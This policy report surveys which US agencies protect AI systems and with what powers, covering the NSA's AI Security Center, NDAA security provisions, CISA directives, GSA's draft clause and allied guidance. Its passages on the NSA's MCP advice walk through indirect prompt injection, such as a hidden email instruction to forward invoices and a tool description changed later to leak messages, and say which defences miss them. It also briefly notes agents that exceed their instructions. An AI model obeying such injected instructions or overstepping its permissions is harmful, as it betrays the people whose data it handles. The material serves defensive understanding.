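| Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | Defense secretary; director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing national-security AI | Defense secretary; director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

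The memorandum names the AI Security Center only in connection with the partnerships. The director can assign it the other tasks, and the baseline practices would suit it well, but the memorandum leaves that choice to him. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, likewise has the director, not the centre, decide which models pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

In the partnerships, the centre may share threat intelligence with companies and run joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It may also help protect data centres and help with security research that companies cannot do alone. Distillation is the only kind of attack that this part of the memorandum names.

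Partners may also receive technical support similar to what the government gives defence contractors. This is probably the memorandum's biggest change to the centre's work. Under the 2024 statute, a developer with no military customers had little claim on the centre beyond its general guidance, but it can now ask for much the same help as a defence contractor.

Another form of help is "personnel vetting". A developer about to give an engineer access to its weights might ask whether the government knows of any ties between her and a foreign intelligence service. This could prevent a theft that a firewall would not stop. An innocent person could also lose a job because of a secret file. The memorandum contains a general commitment to civil liberties but does not say what the engineer may see or contest.

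The wording leaves some doubt about who runs the partnerships. The order is addressed to the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence "and the NSA Director, through the AI Security Center". If the final phrase applies to all four officials, the centre is the government's main point of contact for AI companies that want help with security. If it applies only to the NSA's director, the Energy Department may run partnerships of its own. The second reading seems more natural, since the centre belongs to the NSA and the energy secretary has no authority over it. It also fits a later instruction that agencies "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies, which would hardly be necessary if they all worked through the centre.

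The deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October 2026. The memorandum does not require anyone to announce them, so the public may not learn which companies joined or whether the agencies met the deadline. A presidential memorandum is also easier to undo than a statute. Trump used one sentence to replace his predecessor's memorandum, and a later president could do the same to this one.

### What the mandate lacks

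The mandate gives the centre no power over private companies, so a developer that wants nothing from the government can decline to work with the centre. The centre writes guidance under section 6504, collaborates "on a voluntary basis" under section 6601 and forms partnerships with "willing" companies under the memorandum.

The memorandum's passage on contracts comes closest to compulsion. It directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and certain other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This could frighten a supplier, but the agency heads make the decision, and it affects only companies that have contracts with them.

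There are two arguments for keeping the centre weak. A company may speak more freely about a break-in to an adviser that cannot punish it, and the NSA's secret work makes many people uneasy about giving it authority at home. But the developers with the worst security may be the least inclined to work with it voluntarily. This objection seems stronger in the case of theft, because a foreign state that wants a powerful model needs only one careless developer, even if the careful ones cooperate well.

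The mandate also has no stated budget. Neither section 6504 nor section 6601 provides a sum for the centre, and the memorandum depends on money from Congress. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) puts the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, so the centre's share, if any, is not public. Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report, cites former officials as saying that the administration has proposed several billion dollars more for computing and information technology. It does not specify how much, if any, would go to the centre.

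The centre also has no firm duty to coordinate with other agencies. The clause on NIST was dropped along with the Senate draft, and section 6601 provides only that the director "may" collaborate. The memorandum tells agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable", and it is not addressed to the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI. CAISI and the NSA's centre could therefore separately ask a developer similar questions without breaking a rule. The two centres do work together, as Horizon reports, but section 6504 does not require it.

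### What the fiscal 2027 bill would change

The next intelligence bill, S. 4615, would bring back the test bed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported it on 20 May 2026, and its provisions will become law only if both houses pass them and the president signs. Section 704 would again give researchers subsidised access to models from companies that consent, and this time it specifies testing before release. The director would have to share guidance based on these tests so that vendors could voluntarily fix weaknesses.

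That guidance would cover threats to the models and the risk that foreign actors might use the models for hacking, weapons or surveillance. The centre's role would therefore extend beyond defending AI to preventing attacks that use it. The old duty to coordinate with NIST would not be restored.

Section 704's numbering conflicts with the current law, apparently because the section was drafted from the text as it stood before the December 2025 amendment. In the current law, paragraph (3) of the list of functions covers guidance on theft, and subsection (d) gives the details. The bill would insert the test bed as a new paragraph (3) and its rules as a new subsection (d), and move the theft provisions to paragraph (4) and subsection (f). The list already has a paragraph (4), the open-ended clause, so it would then have two. Worse, the theft provisions would still refer to "(c)(3)" and "(d)",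 which would now cover the test bed, so on a literal reading the duty to publish guidance on theft would become a duty to publish something about the test bed.

A court would probably see this as a drafting mistake, and Congress has time to correct it. The bill also directs the NSA to use infrastructure provided under the Biden order that Trump revoked, another sign that somebody copied the 2024 draft without checking it carefully.

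Section 701 would give the centre a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with companies that develop or run AI, or operate the infrastructure it needs. If the NSA learned that a foreign laboratory was using false accounts to copy an American model's abilities, the centre could warn the developer after removing details that might expose the source. The developer could use the warning only to detect, prevent or limit such activity. To take part, a company would have to provide services to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, so some developers that foreign states might want to steal from could not join. The bill also requires each participant to be a "United States citizen", an unusual requirement for a company.

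The centre could share warnings through the pilot but could not use it to set standards for AI development. The pilot would also affect the closure rule, though perhaps by accident. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the NSA would have to start the pilot by the middle of 2027 and run it, "acting through the Center", until about the middle of 2030, so a director could hardly close the centre in December 2027.

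### The NSA reorganisation

The centre's place within the NSA became uncertain in September 2026, when Gen. Joshua Rudd, the director since March, told his staff that he would create five new organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. The Washington Post first reported the plan on 13 September. According to Infobae, each organisation will have a "mission director" with the effective authority of a deputy director. Rudd planned to begin the change in mid-October and have the new structure fully working by mid-January 2027.

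Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, writes that the new bodies will replace the existing directorates, but the Post's sources did not know whether they would replace the directorates or be added above them. One former official told the Post that Rudd had admitted that the leadership did not yet know how to carry out the plan and would make quick, reversible decisions. The NSA did not comment to either outlet.

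Matishak adds that it was not yet clear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the AI Security Center's parent. The NSA had chosen Bruce Jones to head the Collaboration Center only about three months earlier, according to *NSA Selects David Imbordino, Holly Baroody to Lead Cybersecurity Directorate* (Smith, 2026).

This is partly a legal question, because section 6504 requires the director to establish the AI Security Center "within" the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. If Rudd moves the Collaboration Center into the new cybersecurity organisation with the AI centre still inside it, he plainly complies. If he moves the AI centre alone into the new AI organisation, he could argue that the law fixed where the NSA had to create the centre, not where it must stay. But that reading would leave the word "within" with almost no effect once the NSA had created the centre.

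Abolishing the parent would be even harder to defend, because the AI centre would then be outside the only organisation in which the statute places it. The centre could keep the same staff and functions, so the move would not obviously count as closing it, and the six-month report might not be due. The simplest remedy would be an amendment in the fiscal 2027 bill, which already proposes to change section 6504. The committee reported that bill almost four months before news of the reorganisation came out, and its section 704 does not change the centre's location.

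Where the centre is placed could also affect its work. In the cybersecurity organisation, it would work alongside people whose main job is defence. The AI organisation's duties are not public, but Rudd has concentrated on AI since he took over, and the NSA has given its staff a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary" and sought commercial developers' models for its own use. A centre that answers to the official in charge of adopting AI might get more money and better access to developers, but its staff might also find it harder to tell that official that a model is not yet safe to use.

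## Which agency protects which systems, and with what powers

The AI Security Center can only advise, but the NSA's director can order other agencies to protect certain systems. CISA can do the same for most of the civilian government. Neither power depends on whether a system contains AI. US law divides responsibility by who uses a system and for what, so copies of the same commercial model can come under different rules.

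### National security systems

Govinfo's official copy of *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* defines a national security system as an information system that an agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. The definition also covers other systems critical to military or intelligence missions, except those used for routine business such as payroll or logistics. Any system that is always subject to the rules for classified information also counts, even if it only handles payroll.

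On 12 June 2026 Trump replaced the rules, some dating from 1990, for defending these systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff. Its four members are the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence, the White House budget director and the NSA's director, who all act through deputies or chief information officers. The committee issues directives and standards that agencies must follow on all their national security systems. NIST's cybersecurity standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

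The memorandum defines national security systems more broadly than Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier. It adds Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission. For example, an unclassified AI model that schedules deliveries of spare parts is probably not a national security system under the order, but it is one under the memorandum if tampering with it could ground a fleet of aircraft.

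As National Manager for national security systems, the NSA's director assesses how well agencies defend them, sets minimum requirements for their encryption and may issue emergency directives. Intelligence about an adversary's capability and intent is enough to justify a directive, so the director can act before an attack. For example, if the NSA learned from intercepted messages that a foreign service could plant hidden instructions in documents that an intelligence agency's AI assistant reads, the director could order the agency to disconnect the assistant from outside documents. The director could not order the developer to retrain the model, because directives go to the heads of agencies. If a contractor runs the system, the agency has to make the contractor comply. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems*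 (2026) advises such contractors that the new framework covers them.

The memorandum reduced the director's power to make lasting rules. He had issued binding operational directives, some of them under a 2022 Biden memorandum. The committee had until 10 September 2026 to decide which of the directives' requirements to adopt, after which he was to rescind the directives. A permanent rule about which AI assistants may read classified mail, for example, would now have to come from the committee. The director sits on the committee and supplies its permanent staff, so he probably keeps much of his influence. The director of CISA and the commerce secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, are not members and may only recommend advisers.

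Civilian agencies also have national security systems, such as the State Department's classified networks. The budget director oversees these agencies' compliance, with help from the NSA. The White House said the aim was to give their systems a defence comparable to that of military and intelligence systems. Agencies must now keep an inventory of their national security systems, and the committee had to set up a working group on how civilian agencies identify them. Officials evidently do not always agree on which systems qualify, and if an AI model were misclassified, the wrong agency would be in charge of it.

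### The Defense Department and its suppliers

The defense secretary can give orders about the department's own systems, and Congress specified what some of those orders should cover in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Section 1512 requires him to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by 16 June 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, model tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model.

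This list is far more concrete than the definition of counter-AI in section 6504. The department's policy must cover jailbreaks, for example, whether or not they count as subverting a system's "integrity". The department also had to report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well its AI security worked. The report had to assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorization and from models made in foreign countries of concern. Congress did not require the department to publish it.

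The department's policies bind its staff, but it has to use contracts to impose obligations on companies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the secretary to write a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI systems that the department acquires, covering dangers such as disloyal employees, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make suppliers follow the framework. It is to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department uses to check its suppliers' security. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the law "an important first".

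Section 1513 covers a supplier's model weights, source code and training data as well as the finished product. Suppose the department buys a language model to draft maintenance reports, and the developer also sells it to the public. The contract could require the developer to vet staff and restrict access to the weights in its own data centre, which would protect the public version too. The strictest requirements, for the most capable models, are to resemble those for national security systems, so a company that has never handled classified documents might have to guard its weights almost as strictly as if they were classified.

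Section 1513 could become the government's strongest means of influencing how private developers protect their models, but it has limits. It applies to systems that the department has "acquired", and a developer could argue that a subscription to an online model is not an acquisition. The secretary must fit the requirements narrowly to each supplier's work and weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. Congress required a progress update in June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Lawfare expects the standards to become requirements in all relevant contracts, but section 1513 places duties only on the secretary until the department changes its rules or its contracts.

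The department will also need to decide which models are fit to buy. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that another provision, section 1533, requires by June 2027 a common framework for assessing AI models that includes security requirements.

### Civilian federal agencies

CISA protects civilian agencies' systems mainly through binding operational directives, which the agencies must follow by law. The White House budget office can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its policies. In an emergency, the homeland security secretary, whose department includes CISA, can order an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a system, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. Neither the directives nor the emergency orders apply to national security systems or to Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would be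 debilitating.

CISA may search federal systems for intruders without warning the agencies that own them, whereas the NSA must tell an agency's chief information officer before it examines a national security system. But Congress requires the homeland security secretary to use the least intrusive means possible in an emergency directive and to keep it as short as practicable. Trump's memorandum sets no such conditions on the NSA's director.

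CISA's directives are binding, but it cannot fine an agency that ignores one. Under an earlier directive on urgent patches, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The budget office is responsible for holding agencies accountable.

In Executive Order 14409, Trump told CISA to issue directives and other guidance by 2 July 2026. These were to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand the use of AI-based defensive tools, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get access to them. On 10 June CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest.

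CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of a repair on four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reported that agencies must patch some flaws within three days. ExecutiveGov adds that they have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines.

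CISA justified the short deadline partly by how quickly attackers can now exploit a flaw with AI. The directive therefore treats AI as a threat, and it protects agencies' own AI systems only to the extent that they depend on ordinary software. It relies on CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws. An agency has to patch the server that runs its chatbot, and a specific product's weakness to hidden instructions may also get a CVE number. But no patch that an agency could install in three days fixes a model's general tendency to obey such instructions.

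The directive does not apply directly to contractors. CISA has instead told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). But FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has made its own matching rules mandatory for cloud companies by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A developer that offers its model to agencies through an approved cloud service therefore has to patch the service faster, although CISA has no authority over the developer.

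### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause for AI. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant for all contracts for AI capabilities. After companies objected, GSA published a narrower version in June. Its new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models instead of safeguarding AI systems, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

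The new title reflects a change in what the clause would protect. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version applies only when a language model processes government data. It exempts models inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to what the agency is buying. PubKGroup notes that contractors could not train models on the government's data and would have to report incidents within 72 hours. The clause would not cover an image-recognition model that misreads doctored road signs.

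GSA did raise the risk of manipulation when it asked commenters whether the clause deals adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a hidden change could affect the government's data or decisions. The March draft would have banned foreign AI. The June draft asks contractors to "maximize" use of models from American companies free of foreign control, and it allows incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they add no security risk. Contractors would not have to disclose source code or model weights, so an agency that suspected a backdoor could not use the clause to demand the weights and inspect them.

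An agency usually buys AI through a main contractor, which may rely on several other companies. A clause proposed by the General Services Administration (GSA) distinguishes between the companies that train the model, host it, adapt it and deliver the finished service, and would require the main contractor to pass on a set of duties to each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would extend to companies that have no contract with the government.

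This method works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A contractor can build a service on such a model without speaking to its developer, who has no reason to sign anything. In its comments on the draft, the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, called the obligations "unworkable" for these developers (PSC, 2026). GSA could instead hold the contractor responsible for the model it chose, but the contractor did not train the model and may be unable to tell whether someone has poisoned it.

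The draft does not yet bind anyone. GSA described it as a draft for comment before any formal rulemaking or other action, though Letson and colleagues call it a proposed rule. GSA accepted comments until 3 August 2026.

### Critical infrastructure

Hospitals, banks and power companies mostly belong to private owners or local governments, and CISA's directives do not apply to them. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and security, CISA has "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to take the steps in Directive 26-04. Power companies may still have duties under their own industry's rules.

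Order 14409 offers operators help but doesn't impose requirements on them. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Participation in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws is also voluntary. This help is mainly for finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software, so it would be less useful to a hospital worried that someone has poisoned its diagnostic model.

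### Why the government reaches developers mainly by agreement

CISA and the NSA's director have power over federal agencies and the systems those agencies use. A developer's laboratory is not a federal system, even if it holds a model that a foreign government wants to steal. Neither CISA nor the NSA's director can tell a developer how to store its weights or when to retrain a model, unless the developer runs a system for an agency or accepts security terms in a contract.

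The Trump administration has also chosen not to seek such powers. In Order 14409, Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to require a licence or approval for new models. Developers may ask whether a model's cyber capabilities pass the government's classified threshold. If the capabilities pass, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Passing the threshold does not by itself oblige the developer to do anything.

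Officials also have a practical reason to prefer agreement, since they need the developer's help to find out whether someone is distilling a model. The developer has the weights, the logs of suspicious queries and the engineers who understand the model.

The president could use stronger tools. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to require information from model developers. The firm also considers a model that passes the classified threshold a strong candidate for export controls. Information requirements would help the government learn about a model, and export controls would limit where the developer could send it, but neither is designed to make a model harder to trick. State governments can also impose duties. Crowell & Moring reported that New York's attorney general set up a unit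 in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety laws.

Criminal law applies to everyone, but it targets the attacker. Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who steals a model's weights using a stolen password rather than AI may be guilty of the same computer crime, but the case would not have that priority.

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* mentions a governmentwide ban on Anthropic that resulted from a clash with the Pentagon over permitted uses of the company's models. The threat of lost sales matters less to a developer with few federal customers, and an agency that stops buying from a company loses the contract through which it could have required better security.

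### Powers by type of system

| Systems | Responsible body | Main authority | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; NSA director as National Manager | NSPM-12 | Orders to agencies |
| Other Defense Department systems | Defense secretary | His authority over the department; section 1512 | Orders within the department |
| AI that defence contractors supply | Defense Department | Section 1513 | Contract, once the department writes the terms |
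| Ordinary systems of civilian agencies | CISA, under the budget office's oversight | 44 U.S.C. 3553 | Orders to agencies |
| AI that companies supply to civilian agencies | The purchasing agency; GSA; FedRAMP for cloud services | Contracts and approval rules | Contract; GSA's AI clause is a draft |
| Critical infrastructure | CISA; Treasury for the clearinghouse | Order 14409 | Advice and voluntary help |
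| Private developers' own systems | NSA and its AI Security Center; CAISI | Section 6601; NSPM-11; Order 14409 | Advice and agreements |
| Private users | No single body | General criminal and consumer law | Advice, for AI security |

### One model in three places

Suppose a company sells a language model that summarises documents. An intelligence agency runs a copy on a classified network, the Agriculture Department uses one for grant applications, and a private hospital uses one for patients' letters. Researchers then find two weaknesses. The software that runs the model has a flaw that lets an outsider take over the server, and the software's vendor has released a patch. The model also follows instructions hidden in a certain kind of file, and only the developer can correct this, by training the model further.

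CISA's three-day deadline does not apply on the classified network. The Committee on National Security Systems can direct the agency to install the patch, and the NSA's director can do so in an emergency. Either could also order the agency to stop giving the model the dangerous kind of file.

The Agriculture Department must follow Directive 26-04. If attackers are already using the flaw and the server is open to the internet, the department may have only three days to install the patch. Directive 26-04 will probably not help with the hidden instructions, but the homeland security secretary could order the department to disconnect the model in an emergency directive if the threat to the department were substantial. If GSA's clause were final and in the contract, the supplier would also have to report an incident that exposed the grant applications.

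The hospital gets the same information about the patch but no order from CISA to install it. Federal privacy law requires the hospital to protect patients' records whatever software it uses, so it could be penalized later if it did nothing. A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would be under CISA's order, as the Agriculture Department is, because the VA is also a civilian federal agency.

No agency can use these powers to make the developer retrain the model. If the Defense Department were also a customer, its contract might require a correction under section 1513, and any customer could threaten to leave. If the developer retrains the model, the hospital may receive the new version before the classified network does. A company can update an online service overnight, but staff on a classified network usually have to check the new version and bring it in by hand.

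## Guidance, standards and research the agencies produce

No agency can order a private developer to fix a model, so much of the government's influence depends on what its agencies publish and what research they pay for. A company that wants to protect an AI assistant that reads its staff's email, for example, can easily find advice to limit what the assistant may do. A standard or a set of security controls would turn that advice into requirements an auditor can check, such as that the assistant's account cannot send mail outside the company. With a test method, the company could measure how well the assistant resists attack, perhaps by sending it a thousand emails with hidden instructions and counting how many it obeys. Agencies also fund research into defenses that nobody can buy yet, such as a model that reliably ignores instructions in the mail it reads.

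The agencies have published plenty of advice on attacks against AI. They are much further from finishing a control set.

### The joint guidance documents

National cyber agencies usually write this advice together. Most of it comes from some combination of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "Five Eyes" countries, which also share intelligence.

| Date | Document | Led by | Joined by |
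|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | CISA and Britain | NSA, FBI and agencies of many other countries |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA's centre | CISA, FBI, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA's centre | CISA, FBI, Australia, New Zealand, Britain |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australia | CISA, NSA, Canada, New Zealand, Britain |
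| October 2026 | *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* | Canada | CISA, Australia, New Zealand, Britain |

*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, has 23 co-signing organisations (CISA, 2023), including the cyber agencies of Chile, Estonia, France and Germany. The guidance is mainly for organisations that provide AI systems. It advises them to work out in advance who might attack a system and how, check what they get from suppliers, protect the model and keep it up to date. SiliconANGLE, in *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023), called the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated old security advice. The criticism is fair, though old advice does help against the theft of model weights.

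*Deploying AI Systems Securely* was the NSA centre's first publication, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. It appeared eight months before Congress required the centre to produce guidance. The NSA wrote it for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who run AI that someone else developed. According to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), operators should protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems and put suitable mitigations in place.

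In May 2025 the centre published guidance on securing the data that developers and operators use to train and run AI (NSA, 2025). Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* reports ten recommendations. These include recording where data came from, using digital signatures and keeping data on trusted infrastructure. A signature lets an operator check that nobody has altered a file since the supplier signed it. However, the signature is still valid if the supplier's pictures of stop signs already had yellow stickers and false labels before signing.

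Two later documents cover narrower subjects. In December 2025 CISA, the NSA, their Australian counterpart and others issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control machinery in places like power stations. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* dates a joint sheet on the AI supply chain to March 2026. The sheet covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. TechInformed reports that it is meant to help buyers decide what to ask of vendors.

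The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May 2026 guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with outside tools. It describes a company that gives an agent wide access to its contracts, email and payments to handle purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account made the changes. The agencies tell operators to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions it needs, to expand its freedom in stages, and to require a person's approval for high-stakes actions.

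The October document deals with attacks on availability. AI companies often charge by the token, a small unit of text. In a denial-of-tokens attack, an attacker uses up a customer's allowance, for example by flooding the customer's public chatbot with automated questions. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the customer's bill instead. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance advises operators to reserve capacity for cyber defence, watch for unusual spikes and, if they run critical infrastructure, keep a manual fallback.

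Many other official documents that mention AI are about attackers who use it. On 30 November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warned of hackers who automate break-ins with AI agents, and recommended familiar measures such as patching and stronger logins. In early December 2026, only one of the fifteen newest entries on the NSA's publications list was plainly about an attack on AI, a September advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Another, the October *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) by NIST, the NSA and CISA, mainly concerns agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's help.

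### The NSA's advice against a hidden instruction

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a widely used way of connecting AI models to outside tools such as mailboxes and databases. The NSA's centre published its own advice on the protocol on 20 May 2026 (NSA, 2026). The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) makes nine recommendations.

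The earlier example of indirect prompt injection shows what each one stops and misses. In that example, an email contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices to an outsider, and the assistant can read the mailbox, search the invoices and send email.

The NSA warns that volunteers and companies have stopped maintaining many popular MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to a model. Using a maintained server reduces the chance of an unrepaired flaw, but it doesn't stop the hidden instruction, which works even when the mail connector is functioning correctly.

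The NSA advises operators to **set boundaries** by keeping tools that handle sensitive data apart from the rest and filtering what leaves the network. If the assistant that reads outside mail cannot open the invoices, the attack fails even though it has fooled the model. This probably makes boundaries the strongest of the nine measures. They are also the most inconvenient, because an assistant that pays suppliers needs both the mail and the invoices. A filter can also miss a leak through an approved channel. On GitHub, a site where programmers store code, users had given MCP tools access to all their projects, and a malicious tool could copy private material into a public project on the same site.

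**Parameter validation** means the operator checks that every request to a tool has the expected form and fits its context. Checking that the address is a valid email address would not stop the theft, but a rule that invoices may go only to known customers would.

Each tool runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can access only what it needs. This can prevent an injected instruction from running malicious code elsewhere on the network. But the attacker needs only the ability to send mail, which the mail tool must have to work.

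Cryptographically signing messages, with expiry times, stops an intruder from altering or replaying them between the assistant and its tools. It doesn't help here because the assistant itself writes the harmful request and gives it a valid signature.

To filter outputs, the operator treats whatever one tool returns as untrusted and scans it for hidden instructions before passing it on. This measure addresses the attack most directly and would probably catch a crude instruction in white text, but an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through. The NSA says that security products able to inspect MCP traffic are still limited and need to be used with caution.

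Keeping a log of every request, with its details and the account that made it, may reveal which invoices the attacker got and help staff stop a second theft, though it won't prevent the first.

The last two recommendations, **patching known flaws and scanning for exposed servers**, address weaknesses in the surrounding software. They don't affect a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, fixed a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on the machine. Scanning the network can find a forgotten server that requires no login.

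An attacker can get around even a careful check at installation by changing a tool's description later. In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a malicious server. The malicious server's description of its own tool was harmless when the user installed the server, but after the second use it changed to include instructions that made the assistant reveal the user's messages. Keeping the unknown server away from private messages would have helped.

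The NSA criticises MCP products that handle human approval badly, but human approval is not one of the nine headings. An employee who had to confirm "send three invoices to this address" might well notice the theft, but he might miss it if he confirms two hundred such requests a day.

### Whether the issuers agree

The agencies give operators much the same practical advice, which is to restrict permissions, keep logs, check what suppliers provide and avoid relying on a single defence. Largely the same agencies sign the documents and refer readers from one document to another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the advice than independent agreement would be.

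The agencies disagree somewhat on how new the problem is. The agents guide tells organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". The NSA, which co-wrote that guide, argued in its MCP advice later the same month that agents bring risks that established defences "do not adequately address". An operator can follow both by keeping the ordinary protections and adding new ones, but the two documents could be cited on opposite sides of a decision about whether to fund a specialist team.

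The advice on sensitive work conflicts more directly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The NSA offers advice for "high-stakes" uses of MCP and explains how to separate tools that handle health records or national security information. A hospital following the first document would keep an agent away from patients' letters, but if it followed the second, it might connect the agent through a local server with strict controls. The NSA may have accepted that people will use agents for such work anyway, but it doesn't explain how its advice fits with the earlier limit.

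The agencies' advice on tokens also involves a trade-off. They suggest spreading work across several AI providers so that a customer can switch during an outage, but each extra provider is another supplier to check and another possible way in for an attacker.

### Whether operators follow the guidance

There seem to be no published figures on how many organisations follow these documents. The closest evidence is the NSA's remark that many MCP products omit authentication, so they do not check who is connecting. This suggests that many builders neglect a basic precaution that cyber agencies have recommended for decades. However, it does not measure compliance, because the NSA gives no numbers and does not say whether the builders had read any official advice.

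Better evidence would be hard to collect. The guidance is public and voluntary, so a company can adopt all of it or none without telling anyone. A company that made every recommended change could still be vulnerable, as the invoice example shows.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies already use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting the relevant controls, changing or adding to them, and filling in values the catalogue leaves open. For instance, the catalogue has a general control on giving accounts as few permissions as possible. An overlay for AI agents might add that an agent may not extend its own permissions, and might specify how often someone must review them.

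NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five situations: using a generative assistant, using predictive AI, running one agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The overlays are meant to draw on NIST documents including the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Mondaq describes them as a complement to NIST's more general draft Cyber AI Profile, with the overlays giving more detail on what users and developers should do.

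The work is running late, and companies have meanwhile been connecting agents to their mailboxes. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI and asked for comments on the outline's structure and choice of controls (NIST, 2026). NIST last updated the project page on 20 October 2026, changing "AI" to "SI" in the project's name, and the page still listed no public draft.

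The overlay for developers could matter most for protecting model weights, but its prospects are uncertain. NIST wants to link the controls to its existing advice on secure development and on preventing misuse of powerful models, but it made that work conditional on having the resources (NIST, 2025).

NIST also says the overlays are voluntary. A purchasing agency could still write one into a contract more easily than it could general advice. An auditor could then confirm that a supplier had installed a filter against hidden instructions, but might not learn whether the filter worked.

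### Standards for AI agents

CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI will help industry write standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies; support open-source protocols; and advance research on agents' security and identity.

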